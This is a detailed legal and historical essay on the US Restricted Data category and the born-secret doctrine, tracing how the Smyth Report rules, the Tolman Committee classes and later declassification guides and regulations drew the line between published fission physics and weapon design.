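# Restricted Data and the Born-Secret Doctrine: Where Nuclear Secrecy Divides Fission Physics from Weapon Design

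## The law of Restricted Data

Restricted Data is a category of secret information in United States law that covers nearly everything about nuclear weapons, the materials that go into them and the use of those materials to produce energy. Congress created it in 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs. Officials often call such information "born secret" or "born classified" because, on the usual reading of the law, it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if no official has looked at it. Because most of nuclear physics is in textbooks, people applying the law have repeatedly had to decide where the published physics ends and weapon design begins. Since 2025, AI developers have faced a similar problem in choosing what nuclear text to train their models on.

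Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium-235, when a neutron strikes it. This releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor keeps the reaction at a steady rate, while a weapon lets it grow uncontrolled.

The same measurements and materials therefore serve both uses. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of a treatise on government secrecy, Arvin Quist recounts that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann proved in Berlin in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and that within months many physicists saw that a bomb might be possible. When the Senate took up the subject after the war, Senator Johnson, a member of its committee, could not recall any scientific witness who thought the military and peaceful uses could be separated.

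### What the definition covers

Congress wrote its first definition into the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* and replaced it eight years later in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, whose wording is still in force. Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- "the production of special nuclear material", which is the legal term for plutonium and enriched uranium;
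- "the use of special nuclear material in the production of energy", which in practice means reactors.

Data stop being Restricted Data only when officials declassify them or move them into another category. The Department of Energy (DOE), which now administers the system, paraphrases "all data" as "all information" in its glossary entry *Restricted Data*.

The 1954 Act defines "design" broadly enough that a calculation on paper can count as weapon design. The term includes drawings, specifications, and the research and development data that bear on them, and "research and development" includes "theoretical analysis". The Act defines "atomic weapon" more narrowly, as the explosive device without the missile or aircraft that carries it, if the carrier can be separated from the device.

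The part about materials applies whether the product goes into a bomb or a power station. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb program (the Manhattan Project), explained to senators in November 1945 why materials mattered. According to Quist, he testified that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been the hardest task, harder than building the bomb once the material was in hand. The part about energy, read literally, covers all of reactor engineering.

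The 1946 wording mentioned the manufacture and use of weapons but not their design, and it had "fissionable material" where the later Act has "special nuclear material". The Senate wanted the new term because the government was also working on controlled fusion by 1954, and the term could also cover the fuel of a fusion reactor.

Neither version distinguishes general principles from usable details. Any fact that concerns a weapon is "data concerning" it, even one that a good student could derive from a textbook. The statute therefore leaves officials to separate fission physics from bomb design afterwards, when they decide what to release.

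### Secrecy before any decision

Information about a radar or a diplomatic negotiation is ordinarily open until an authorized official decides, under a presidential executive order, that it needs protection. It is then called National Security Information. Restricted Data, Quist explains, requires no such decision. Any information that fits the definition is already in the category, and the government can only remove it, although Quist concedes in a footnote that someone at the Energy Department still has to judge whether it fits. The reasoning was that a new discovery about atomic energy might matter so much to national security that control could not wait for an official decision.

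The definition of Restricted Data does not contain the phrase "born classified," and the 1954 Act does not describe Restricted Data as classified. Readers have to infer its classified status from the procedure Congress set out for declassifying it.

Information can be Restricted Data even if the government does not own it. A private person without a security clearance can produce Restricted Data and then have no right to possess what he or she has written. The Department of Energy last classified privately generated information in 2001.

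In practice, officials have softened the rule. The Department first decides whether new information falls within the definition and, if it does, whether to declassify it immediately. Under 1998 regulations, officials should not classify information, and should declassify it, where there is "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy. Quist is not sure that the Act allows them this much freedom, since Congress, not the official, made the data secret. An older exception covers research on new ways of separating isotopes. Under rules dating from 1967, most such work can remain unclassified until it shows a reasonable prospect of yielding special nuclear material in practical quantities.

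These accommodations are sensible, but they bring back the step that the born-secret reading removes, in which a person judges whether a particular piece of knowledge is dangerous.

### From "adversely affecting" to "undue risk"

Data lose their restricted status only through declassification, so the test for it is important. In 1946 Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over from the Army, release data that it could publish "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". In 1954 Congress changed the condition to "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

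The old test was severe. If publishing a measurement would help a foreign program a little and American medicine a great deal, the little help was enough to keep it secret. A risk is only "undue" in relation to something else, so the new test invites officials to weigh the benefit too. Congress also lengthened the list of benefits. Both Acts tell the Commission to encourage the free exchange of ideas that scientific progress requires. The 1954 Act adds industrial progress, public understanding and the enlargement of "the fund of technical information". All of this is still in the U.S. Code, under *Policy of Commission*, along with a duty to keep Restricted Data under continuous review. (The Code still refers to "the Commission", although Congress split up that agency in 1974 and gave its powers over secrecy to the Energy Department in 1977.)

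The change reflected a different view of reactors. In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping a country build reactors meant helping it build bombs. By 1954 American companies wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower had offered peaceful nuclear technology to the world in his Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953. Quist argues that Congress had by then implicitly accepted the risk of spreading reactor technology, and it relied on safeguards to stop anyone diverting material to military use.

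A large release of information followed between 1955 and 1978. Quist judges that some of it went too far and gave other countries more help toward weapons than anyone had expected. India's 1974 nuclear explosion increased this concern. But officials had always read the 1954 Act as giving them no power to reclassify Restricted Data once they had declassified it. They could still release information they had wrongly kept secret, but they could not reverse a mistaken declassification.

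Officials and Congress have since loosened this a little. The 1998 regulations let the Department classify newly generated information in a field it had opened earlier, provided the information has not spread widely. In 2013 Congress allowed certain data in other classified categories to return to the Restricted Data category, but this does not cover information already published. The U.S. Code's notes to *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, current to December 2025, list no later amendment to that section.

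### Penalties and injunctions

The main criminal provision, which the U.S. Code gives under *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who has such data, "lawfully or unlawfully". It contains two offenses, and the difference between them is the state of mind of the person who discloses:

- Disclosure "with intent to injure the United States", or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation, carries a sentence of up to life in prison.
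- Disclosure with "reason to believe" that someone will use the data for either of those ends carries up to ten years and a fine of up to $50,000.

The 1946 Act also allowed a court to impose death for disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, if the jury recommended it. Congress removed the death penalty for these offenses in 1969. Acquiring Restricted Data with hostile intent is a separate crime, also punishable by life imprisonment.

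People inside the system are under a stricter rule with a much lighter penalty. A present or former official, soldier, contractor or licensee who knowingly passes Restricted Data to an unauthorized person faces a fine of up to $12,500, even without a hostile purpose, according to the U.S. Code's pages from *Receipt of Restricted Data* onward. The same section applies to anyone who conspires to communicate or receive the data.

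A writer who has never held a clearance might work out Restricted Data from library books and want to publish it without meaning any harm. To convict under the main provision, prosecutors would have to show that the writer had reason to believe someone would use the article to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The provision is therefore much narrower than a flat ban on disclosure, and "born secret" describes the status of the information better than it describes the criminal liability of everyone who repeats it.

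The government can also act before a crime occurs. When any person "is about to engage" in a violation, the Attorney General may ask a court for an injunction, under a section of the U.S. Code that dates from 1954 and had a forerunner in 1946. Such an injunction is a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, which American courts otherwise grant very reluctantly. The government must make its case to a judge, without a jury. It used this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a magazine that was about to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. Because the judge must find a threatened violation, the "reason to believe" condition applies to injunctions too.

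The Act does not give this backing to ordinary secrets, known as National Security Information. Under the rule *Violations* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, courts can issue orders to stop breaches of the atomic energy statutes, but protection of National Security Information depends on the sanctions of an executive order.

### One memo in four categories

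Three other categories of information have names confusingly similar to Restricted Data. A harmless document helps to tell them apart. Suppose a plant that assembles nuclear weapons sends out a one-page order for gray paint for the outside of a bomb.

Under a literal reading of the definition, the order is data concerning the manufacture of an atomic weapon. It became Restricted Data as the clerk typed it, without anyone having to show that revealing the color of a bomb could cause harm. It stays Restricted Data until somebody declassifies it, unless a standing rule has already declassified the subject.

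The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly remove data from the Restricted Data category if the data are mainly about the military use of weapons, such as a list of how many bombs at an air base need repainting. The data then become Formerly Restricted Data. The name is misleading because the data are still classified, but a soldier with an ordinary military clearance can now read them without the special clearance for atomic energy information.

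The Atomic Energy Act does not cover a memo about paint for a conventional bomb. The memo is unclassified unless an official decides that releasing it would damage national security, in which case it becomes National Security Information.

Finally, if the order tells the painters when the guards leave a loading door unlocked, the Department may treat that detail as Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, which it can withhold even though the information is not classified. Congress created the category in 1981, a year after it gave the NRC a similar power over security details at civilian plants. It covers security measures, the design of certain nuclear facilities and some declassified weapon information. The Department can invoke it only where release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, sabotage or the illegal production of weapons significantly more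 likely. Since 1983 the category has applied only to defense programs. The Department's regulations limit it to government information and exempt documents already in wide circulation.

| Category | How information enters it | Test for release |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data | By statute, on creation | No "undue risk" to defense and security |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Joint decision of the Energy and Defense Departments | No "unreasonable risk" to defense and security |
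| National Security Information | An official's decision under an executive order | No reasonable expectation of damage to national security |
| Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information | The Energy Department's decision, under a 1981 provision | No reasonable expectation of significant harm through theft, sabotage or illegal weapon production |

The release tests for the three classified categories come from a comparison that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, keeps online. The unclassified category exists largely to make up for a weakness in the others. Quist thinks Congress created it because the Department had no way to reclassify weapon information that it regretted releasing. Critics objected, including in a departmental review in the 1990s, that technical information sensitive enough to withhold should stay classified.

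### What Congress had in mind in 1946

The bill that became the 1946 Act originally restricted a narrower category of information. When Senator McMahon introduced it on December 20, 1945, it divided "basic scientific information", which would circulate freely, from "related technical information", which the Commission would control. Basic information included theoretical knowledge and any result that could be achieved, but not the techniques for achieving it.

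This division is very close to the distinction between mechanism and usable detail that people still try to draw, and the senators could not make it work. W. H. Davis, a witness at the hearings in January 1946, told them that in his experience basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". The final Act dropped the division and covered both kinds of knowledge.

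The historian Alex Wellerstein dates the change to late in the process. His chronology *Liminal 1946* (2013), on the blog *Restricted Data*, places what he calls a "draconian secrecy provision" in April 1946, when the bill was in committee, along with changes that gave the military an official place in the Commission's work. Wellerstein (2012) describes Restricted Data as a "new and sweeping category" in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Benjamin Wilson (2021) connects the category to the spy scare of the time in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy. He writes that it might never have existed if Groves had not leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada just as the committee was at work.

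The drafters may not have foreseen that their wording would make a private citizen's own idea secret at birth. Wellerstein's dates suggest that senators put the provision together quickly and under alarm, which makes a worked-out doctrine less likely. In 1946, the government also owned essentially all the country's fissionable material, and most atomic information came from its own laboratories. Quist notes in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that everything inside the Manhattan Project had already been "born classified", so "all data" may have seemed a fair description of the government's own files.

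There is evidence on the other side, though. Quist reads the legislative history as showing that Congress was far more interested in controlling information than in disseminating it, and worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak. The 1946 Act also required "any person" who made an invention useful in producing fissionable material or in atomic weapons to report it to the Commission, directly or through a patent application, generally within sixty days. The committee had evidently considered inventors outside the government. But a duty to report an invention does not make the invention secret from the start. Congress clearly meant to control atomic information as a whole, but it is much harder to show that it intended the full born-secret doctrine, which covers private ideas too.

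No court has settled whether the doctrine is constitutional. The 1979 case is the only one in which the government has sued a private party who refused to comply, and it ended without a final ruling. A district judge granted a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the suit after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. An FAS-published review of Wellerstein's book calls the classification of privately generated information "constitutionally questionable".

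## The Smyth Report and the Tolman Committee, 1939–1946

American physicists began keeping fission research secret in 1939, seven years before Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act. They withheld basic science because nobody had yet built a reactor or designed a bomb, and the important unknowns were about how uranium behaves when a neutron hits it. In August 1945 the government published much of that science in the Smyth Report but kept the engineering secret.

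### Withholding basic physics

The first attempt at secrecy came from Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the episode from letters and interviews. When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, physicists wanted to know how many new neutrons, if any, a splitting uranium nucleus releases, since a chain reaction needs more than one. On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that it might become necessary to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" When he wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard, he did not mention secrecy.

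By mid-March both groups had found the neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, but asked the journal to hold them. Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would submit papers as usual to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

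Joliot refused. His group had already announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. They thought power stations were much nearer than bombs, and they needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for the work. They strongly doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. American press reports also made it look as if the secret was out. In April the French published their estimate of the number of neutrons released, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium.

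In 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back one of his own papers. He then asked Fermi not to publish his measurement of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which determines whether a reactor can use it. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists measured the same quantity, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, a much rarer material that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

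The gaps closed that summer. In June, two Berkeley physicists published a result without realizing that it bore on making bomb material, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. By then, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was running a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official history of the bomb project, describes how journal editors sent Breit papers they were unsure about publishing. He circulated them to the subcommittee's members, then told the editors whether to print them.

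This second attempt succeeded partly because it required much less cooperation. In 1939 any one laboratory in four countries could defeat the plan by publishing, and one did. By mid-1940 the countries at war had stopped publishing on fission, so Breit needed only the editors of American journals. He also told them that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. France was falling by then, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The government's only involvement was an admiral's suggestion that the scientists might censor themselves.

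Outsiders could easily see the silence, though. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

### The rule for the Smyth Report

By 1944 the leaders of the Manhattan Project were planning what to publish once they had used the bomb. In March they asked Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who worked on the project, to write a general account. By May 1945 Groves, his adviser Richard Tolman, and Smyth had written down the rules that governed its contents. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes these as the first declassification rules for the bomb.

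An item had to meet at least one condition in each of three groups. Quist reproduces the text, which amounts to this:

1. The item is important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, *or* it is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists generally know it already, *or* they could deduce or guess it from what they know, once they also know that the project succeeded.
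3. It has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, *or* a small group could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The "small group" was fifteen people, no more than five of them senior. Quist is clear that an item had to pass all three groups of criteria, though the printed text has a stray "or" before the third. Great scientific value could not make up for failing the second or third. Smyth omitted the construction of a bomb.

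The second group assumes that the bomb's success is public knowledge, although in May 1945 nobody had yet tested one. That success became public on August 6, with the bombing of Hiroshima. *Declassifying Classified Information*, another chapter of the treatise on secrecy, treats the bombing as the first major declassification, because it revealed that a fission weapon could be made. Nagasaki revealed that one could be made with plutonium. Other governments could now spend heavily on a bomb without fearing that it was impossible. In 1962, Smyth called this "the great disclosure" in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*.

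The third group accounted for most of the cuts. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes a letter of April 1945 in which Smyth told Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, what had to be removed. Groves wanted to take out the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because an average scientist could hardly do such work without materials he could not get, but the nuclear physics could stay. Smyth had already dropped nearly all the numerical constants, which he thought would add little. The published book has two paragraphs on the Hanford plutonium works, which used a fifth of the project's resources.

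Readers therefore came away thinking that physicists had built the bomb. In August 1944 the physics divisions made up about 20% of the staff at Los Alamos, slightly less than chemistry. Wellerstein, drawing on a dissertation by Rebecca Press Schwartz, attributes the report's emphasis on physics to both security and professional self-interest, since Smyth and most of the project's leaders were physicists. He notes that the chapters on enriching uranium look detailed to an untrained eye, but they explain the principles, with almost nothing about the practical problems or how engineers solved them.

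The Senate abandoned this same division between mechanism and usable detail a year later. Smyth and Tolman could apply it because they asked who could discover a fact, with what equipment and how quickly. A physicist can usually give rough answers to those questions without having to decide whether the fact is "basic".

The test assumes that competent people get the right answer. Fermi's neutron measurement of 1940 would probably have passed the third group, since a small university team had made it. But German physicists, who were also competent, got the measurement wrong. So a fact that a rival could in principle discover may still be worth keeping secret for a few years.

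### A limit on what people could say

Groves had his own reason for wanting the book. About half a million people had worked on the project, by Wellerstein's figure, and after Hiroshima many of them would want to talk about it. They could discuss anything in the report and had to treat everything else as secret. In his foreword, which OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* quotes, Groves told readers that "no requests for additional information should be made" and threatened anyone who disclosed more with the Espionage Act. (OSTI is the Energy Department's technical information office.)

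He had learned at Hanford that when he banned all news about the site, local reporters dug up a good deal by themselves, but when he gave them a little, they tended to be satisfied. He also had Smyth name more people in the report because he feared that scientists who felt cheated of credit would reveal secrets in claiming it. Smyth later remarked that both those who wanted to publish as much as possible and those who wanted to publish as little as possible had supported the report.

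The limit restrained only people who had something to lose by crossing it. At the University of Pennsylvania, a group of physicists who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on the report. Wellerstein recounts that they used it as a starting point and deduced what more they could from their own knowledge.

### Whether it released too much

The decision to publish was contested until the last moment. Opponents argued that the report would help the Soviet Union too much, and the British agreed only under pressure. President Truman heard both sides on August 9, the day of the Nagasaki bombing. Vannevar Bush, one of the science administrators who had proposed the report, wrote in his memoirs that Truman stared at the ceiling, regretted having to make such decisions, and ordered the release. The public had the report by August 12.

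According to *Loose Talk*, Shapin's (2021) review of Wellerstein's book, the Smyth Report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it avidly. A state railway publishing house in Moscow published the Russian edition, *Atomnaia energiia dlia voennykh tselei* (1946). In 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared it with the originals. The Army's first printing, in August 1945, had included a sentence about an unexpected difficulty in the Hanford reactors, which the Princeton edition dropped in September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton text but included the sentence. They had evidently compared the two American editions, and the deletion could only have drawn their attention to the sentence.

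It is much harder to say how far the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet bomb. *Declassifying Classified Information* concedes that the report contained material "very helpful" to countries wanting nuclear weapons. Some critics at the time feared the general picture more than any detail, because a country that knows which methods worked can avoid the others and discover the details as it goes along.

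Smyth answered that any large industrial country with good scientists could eventually build a bomb once it knew that one was possible, and that publication could affect only how soon. He thought it impossible to tell how much other countries owed to American publications and how much to their spies, but guessed that neither mattered much compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain of success. He pointed out that the United States had released no official information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union built one quickly.

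He was defending his own book, but other evidence supports his view. TIME's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports a RAND Corporation study by Kramish and Melville Ruggles, which found from Soviet journals that Russian atomic work had begun at about the same time as the American. Soviet spies also supplied the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which Smyth had left out. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) estimated that the information needed for talks at the United Nations might save a capable country up to one year out of five. That information was different from what Smyth had published, but the estimate suggests that officials expected disclosure to shorten their lead by months rather than decades. The Smyth Report probably spared Soviet scientists some wasted effort before their first bomb test in August 1949, but nobody has been able to say how much.

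Graham (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, calling the book an intelligence operation that misled foreign governments by dwelling on physics when the real difficulty lay in chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, replied in a published comment that the information was accurate and that its purpose was to show where the lines of secrecy ran. Von Hippel has the better case, because Graham shows that Smyth left a great deal out, which can mislead a reader, but not that he printed anything false.

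### The Tolman Committee

The Smyth Report could not remain the limit on disclosure for long, because scientists wanted to publish their wartime research and the companies that had worked on the project wanted their reports declassified. In early November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a declassification policy. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Oppenheimer and Lawrence, first met on November 13 and reported on November 17.

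The Tolman Committee's members doubted that concealing scientific information could contribute to national security "in any long term". They saw good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought the same control would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty. John Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the system, explained their reasoning in *Physics Today* in November 1950. The members had spent the war under great pressure to fill gaps in scientific knowledge, even though American science had been strong before it. The next emergency would require new knowledge and more trained people, and secrecy would reduce the supply of both.

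The argument is good, although it came from people whose careers depended on publishing. It also depends on a country gaining more from its own open research than its rivals do from reading it, which is more plausible for general science than for the working details of a plant.

The committee listed eight considerations in favor of release and three against. Six concerned progress in science and technology generally and in the military and nonmilitary sides of nuclear science and nuclear technology. The other two were that people outside the project already substantially knew the information, and that they could readily get it by theory or minor experiment. The three considerations against release were harm to military security, to the American position in international discussions, and to patents. The members considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" as a reason for release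 but decided against it. They expected the weights of these considerations to change with experience, general knowledge, and the international situation.

They then sorted the project's information into three classes:

- **Class I**, for immediate release, was basic science with little direct application to producing bomb materials or to military use. Manley's examples include elementary reactor theory, most medical research and many general-purpose instruments.
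- **Class II** was information that would benefit the country but also bore directly on production or weapons. Its release would depend on how likely and how near war seemed.
- **Class III** was to stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really diminished. It included weapon design, key technological achievements, and figures for production and stockpiles. The committee held back the figures so that the President and Congress could decide what to disclose about military policy.

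### Three items under both schemes

Three kinds of item show how the schemes differ.

The average number of neutrons that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits is now in textbooks. It easily met the Smyth rule for release, because it helps to explain the project, the French had published an estimate in 1939, and small university teams had measured it. The Tolman Committee was more cautious and put the "nuclear characteristics of certain critical isotopes" in Class II. A more accurate value from the project might therefore have to wait, even though a rough one was already in print. Manley describes reviewers arguing over whether to withhold a value good to two percent if one from before the project was good to ten percent.

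The second item is the working design of a large reactor, which could make plutonium for bombs or heat for a power station. It fails the third group of the Smyth rule because it bears directly on making bombs and no college laboratory could work it out in a year. The Smyth Report could include only the general principle. Under the Tolman scheme, the design falls in Class II, so it stays secret for now but could be released later.

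The last, the monthly output of a plutonium plant, belongs in Class III. Scientists could not deduce it from published physics, and no college experiment would reveal it, so it fails the Smyth rule on both counts.

| Item | Smyth rule | Tolman class |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons released per fission | Release | Rough value already public; precise value probably Class II |
| Working design of a large reactor | Withhold all but the principle | Class II |
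| Monthly output of a plutonium plant | Withhold | Class III |

Both schemes keep the production figure secret. It is the easiest of the three to protect because a rival cannot discover it by experiment and would need a spy or a very good guess. The schemes differ mainly on the reactor design. The Smyth rule dealt with a single book and had no provision for revising a decision later, while the committee expected to release such technology once the risk of war had fallen.

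### The first guide

With the approval of Truman and the Secretary of War, Groves had the committee's lists turned into a declassification guide dated March 30, 1946. The guide was secret, and the Army issued it in separate parts because the committee had warned that a complete list of topics would give an overall picture of the project. Each reviewer received only the parts he needed.

A document went first to the director of the laboratory or other organization responsible for it, and then to a "Responsible Reviewer", a scientist in the same field. If both agreed to release it, an office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the final decision. At first the Army refused to publish anything the guide did not specifically list as unclassified. Several scientists objected that the details were supposed to be left to the reviewers' judgment, and they soon got their way.

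Some people argued that collecting scattered facts in one volume did more damage than releasing them separately, a problem now called compilation. Manley doubted this because an active competitor could collect the facts himself. Reviewers also disagreed about whether a harmless measurement became revealing when readers knew which laboratory had made it, and about how wide a "buffer area" to keep around the central secrets.

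In August 1946 the four senior reviewers, including Manley, told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two was bad for the country. By the end of the year the system had declassified about 500 documents, which many scientists outside the project considered very few. The Atomic Energy Commission took over the committee's policy in January 1947, but the new Act's strict test for release left little room to weigh benefits, as Class II required.

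## Declassification guides and the errors made in using them

The Army's declassification guide of March 1946 was the first of hundreds. By the mid-1990s the Energy Department had more than 50 classification guides at its headquarters and about 800 more at its field offices and contractors' sites. Each guide lists topics with a ruling on each, and a reviewer looks up the topics a document covers. About 5,000 employees and contractors had the authority to classify documents this way, according to the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995).

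### From general policy to a single document

The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) describes a hierarchy of guides. A single policy guide at the top, dated June 1993, turned national policy into general rules. Program guides applied those rules to work that several field offices shared or that the Department did with another agency. Field offices and contractors wrote local guides for their own technical areas and had them approved. At the lowest level, reviewers decided how to mark individual documents.

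In the example of the gray bomb paint order, the policy guide might have a rule that manufacturing details are secret if they would help someone copy a weapon. A program guide for that type of bomb would apply the rule to the bomb's parts and finishes, and the plant's local guide might have an entry for exterior paint. The reviewer at the plant needs only the local guide. But if officials in Washington decide that paint no longer matters, the plant will keep marking its paint orders secret until someone revises the local guide too.

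The rules give reviewers little discretion. The regulation now in force, the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), requires them to rely on a guide, an official bulletin or an earlier document whose paragraphs carry their own markings. They may rule only on subjects they know. If no guidance covers a piece of information, they must refer it upward and protect the document as Secret until the director of the Department's Office of Classification decides. Reviewers are probably less strict in practice. The National Research Council thought that experts, who know the rules of their own field, no doubt mark documents without studying the guide.

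Declassifying a fact does not change the stamps on existing documents. Someone still has to read each document to see what else is in it. *Declassifying Classified Information* explains that only government employees may declassify information, but some contractors' employees may declassify documents by following the guides. In 1995 the Department estimated that it held 280 million classified pages. An experienced reviewer could read about 200 a day, and a colleague then checked the result. The National Research Council calculated that reviewing all the pages at that rate would take almost 9,000 person-years and cost about $900 million.

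### The form of an entry

Many entries in declassification guides are a single sentence beginning "The fact that". For the bombing of Hiroshima, *Declassifying Classified Information* lists "the fact that a nuclear fission bomb can be produced using enriched uranium" as unclassified. An entry releases only the statement in it, so Nagasaki needed a separate entry with plutonium in place of uranium, and neither entry releases anything about how to build the bomb.

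A local guide for the paint shop might have two entries:

- The fact that the outside of the bomb is gray is unclassified.
- The number of bombs painted in a month is secret.

A reviewer could then release the paint order after removing the quantity, because a reader might use that number to work out the plant's output. With the guide, the reviewer does not have to decide whether "data concerning" weapons include paint. Another reviewer using the same guide should, at least in principle, remove the same number.

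Entries about unclassified facts can be published without harm, but an entry that states a classified fact reveals the secret it is meant to protect. A foreign reader can learn where to look even from an entry that names only a topic, and could use a few hundred such entries as a list of research priorities. The Army had split up its 1946 guide for this reason, and in 1995 some volumes of the Department's guide were classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Selected Energy Department Documents on Secrecy and Security Policy* includes a 2005 guide to historical records that the Department released only with parts removed. A writer without a clearance therefore cannot simply look up what is classified.

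Outsiders have been able to see some of the facts that officials have released. The Department of Energy used to publish a cumulative list of its declassification decisions since 1946. It did not publish the eighth and last edition, a 169-page document dated January 2002, which it marked "Official Use Only." The Federation of American Scientists obtained that edition through a freedom-of-information request, according to the group's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002*. Withholding it was odd, since the list consisted of decisions to release information. In its annual report for 2000, the Department explained that the Cold War had held back declassification of much weapons-related information in the 1970s and 1980s. The number of declassification decisions rose sharply in 1998, after the Department reviewed its whole policy.

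### What officials weigh

Each entry rests on a judgment about risk and benefit. The Tolman Committee wrote down its considerations in 1945, and *Declassifying Classified Information* collects the lists its successors used in 1974, 1987 and 1990, with an addition in 1992. The table compares them with the criteria in the 2018 regulation.

| Consideration | 1974 | 1987 | 1990–1992 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
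| Help to foreign weapon programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and to terrorists |
| Benefit to American programs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the information is already public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if widely known |
| Effort needed to obtain it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only whether it is "readily apparent" to experts |
| Foreign relations or negotiations | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Credibility of the secrecy system | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
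| Public discussion and education | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The criterion of how much effort it takes to obtain a fact descends from the Smyth rule about a small group in a college laboratory. The 1987 version is the closest to that rule and is based on how far someone could duplicate the information "through simple theoretical calculations and experiments". Other versions are based on the resources originally spent to get the information, which are easier to look up but less relevant, because a rival may need only a week to obtain a fact that took the United States years of work once better computers are available.

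Credibility became a criterion in 1987. People who see officials guarding a fact that is already in a textbook are likely to take other secrets less seriously. The value of information to public discussion was dropped from the list in 1990. Quist restored it in his own proposed criteria, and it is in the regulation today.

None of these lists assigns weights, so two officials could agree about every consideration and still reach opposite rulings. The Atomic Energy Commission dealt with this in 1974 by setting a different balance for each of five areas of information. In one area, holding back hostile countries mattered more than American progress, while in another, advancing American technology came first. Elsewhere, officials could declassify only if the advantage clearly outweighed the risk. Quist finds the wording for the strictest area strange, since releasing information can hardly slow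 a rival down. Varying the balance by subject is more practical than looking for one test that suits both reactors and warheads.

### The current regulation

The government-wide rules are in Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department rewrote them in December 2018, and the new version took effect on January 22, 2019. The Department had received one relevant comment on the proposal, about an outdated appeals deadline.

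When new information turns up that no guide covers, the director of the Office of Classification works through three steps:

1. The director checks that nobody wants the information secret for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding a violation of the law, preventing embarrassment or restraining competition.
2. The director looks for the subject in two lists, one of areas presumed to be Restricted Data and the other of areas presumed unclassified.
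3. The director weighs seven criteria, which cover the considerations in the table's last column. If "significant doubt" about the need for secrecy remains, the information stays unclassified.

The two lists of presumptions are the nearest thing to a public map of the line. Several of their items form pairs:

| Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
|---|---|
| General descriptions of how processes for making nuclear material work | Details of the critical steps or components |
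| Properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure | Properties of materials in a nuclear explosion, if mainly useful for weapons |
| Civilian power reactors, apart from enrichment technology | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not need |
| The date, place and approximate yield of a past American test | The yields of particular weapons |

In 1946 Congress gave up on separating basic science from technique. The regulation makes much the same separation, but as a presumption that an official can overrule. It defines "generally" to mean as a rule and not in every case. This flexibility is probably why the distinction survives in the regulation after failing in the bill. W. H. Davis objected that the two kinds of knowledge blend into each other, which makes the distinction unworkable in a statute that has to sort everything in advance, but not for an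 official who can decide hard cases individually.
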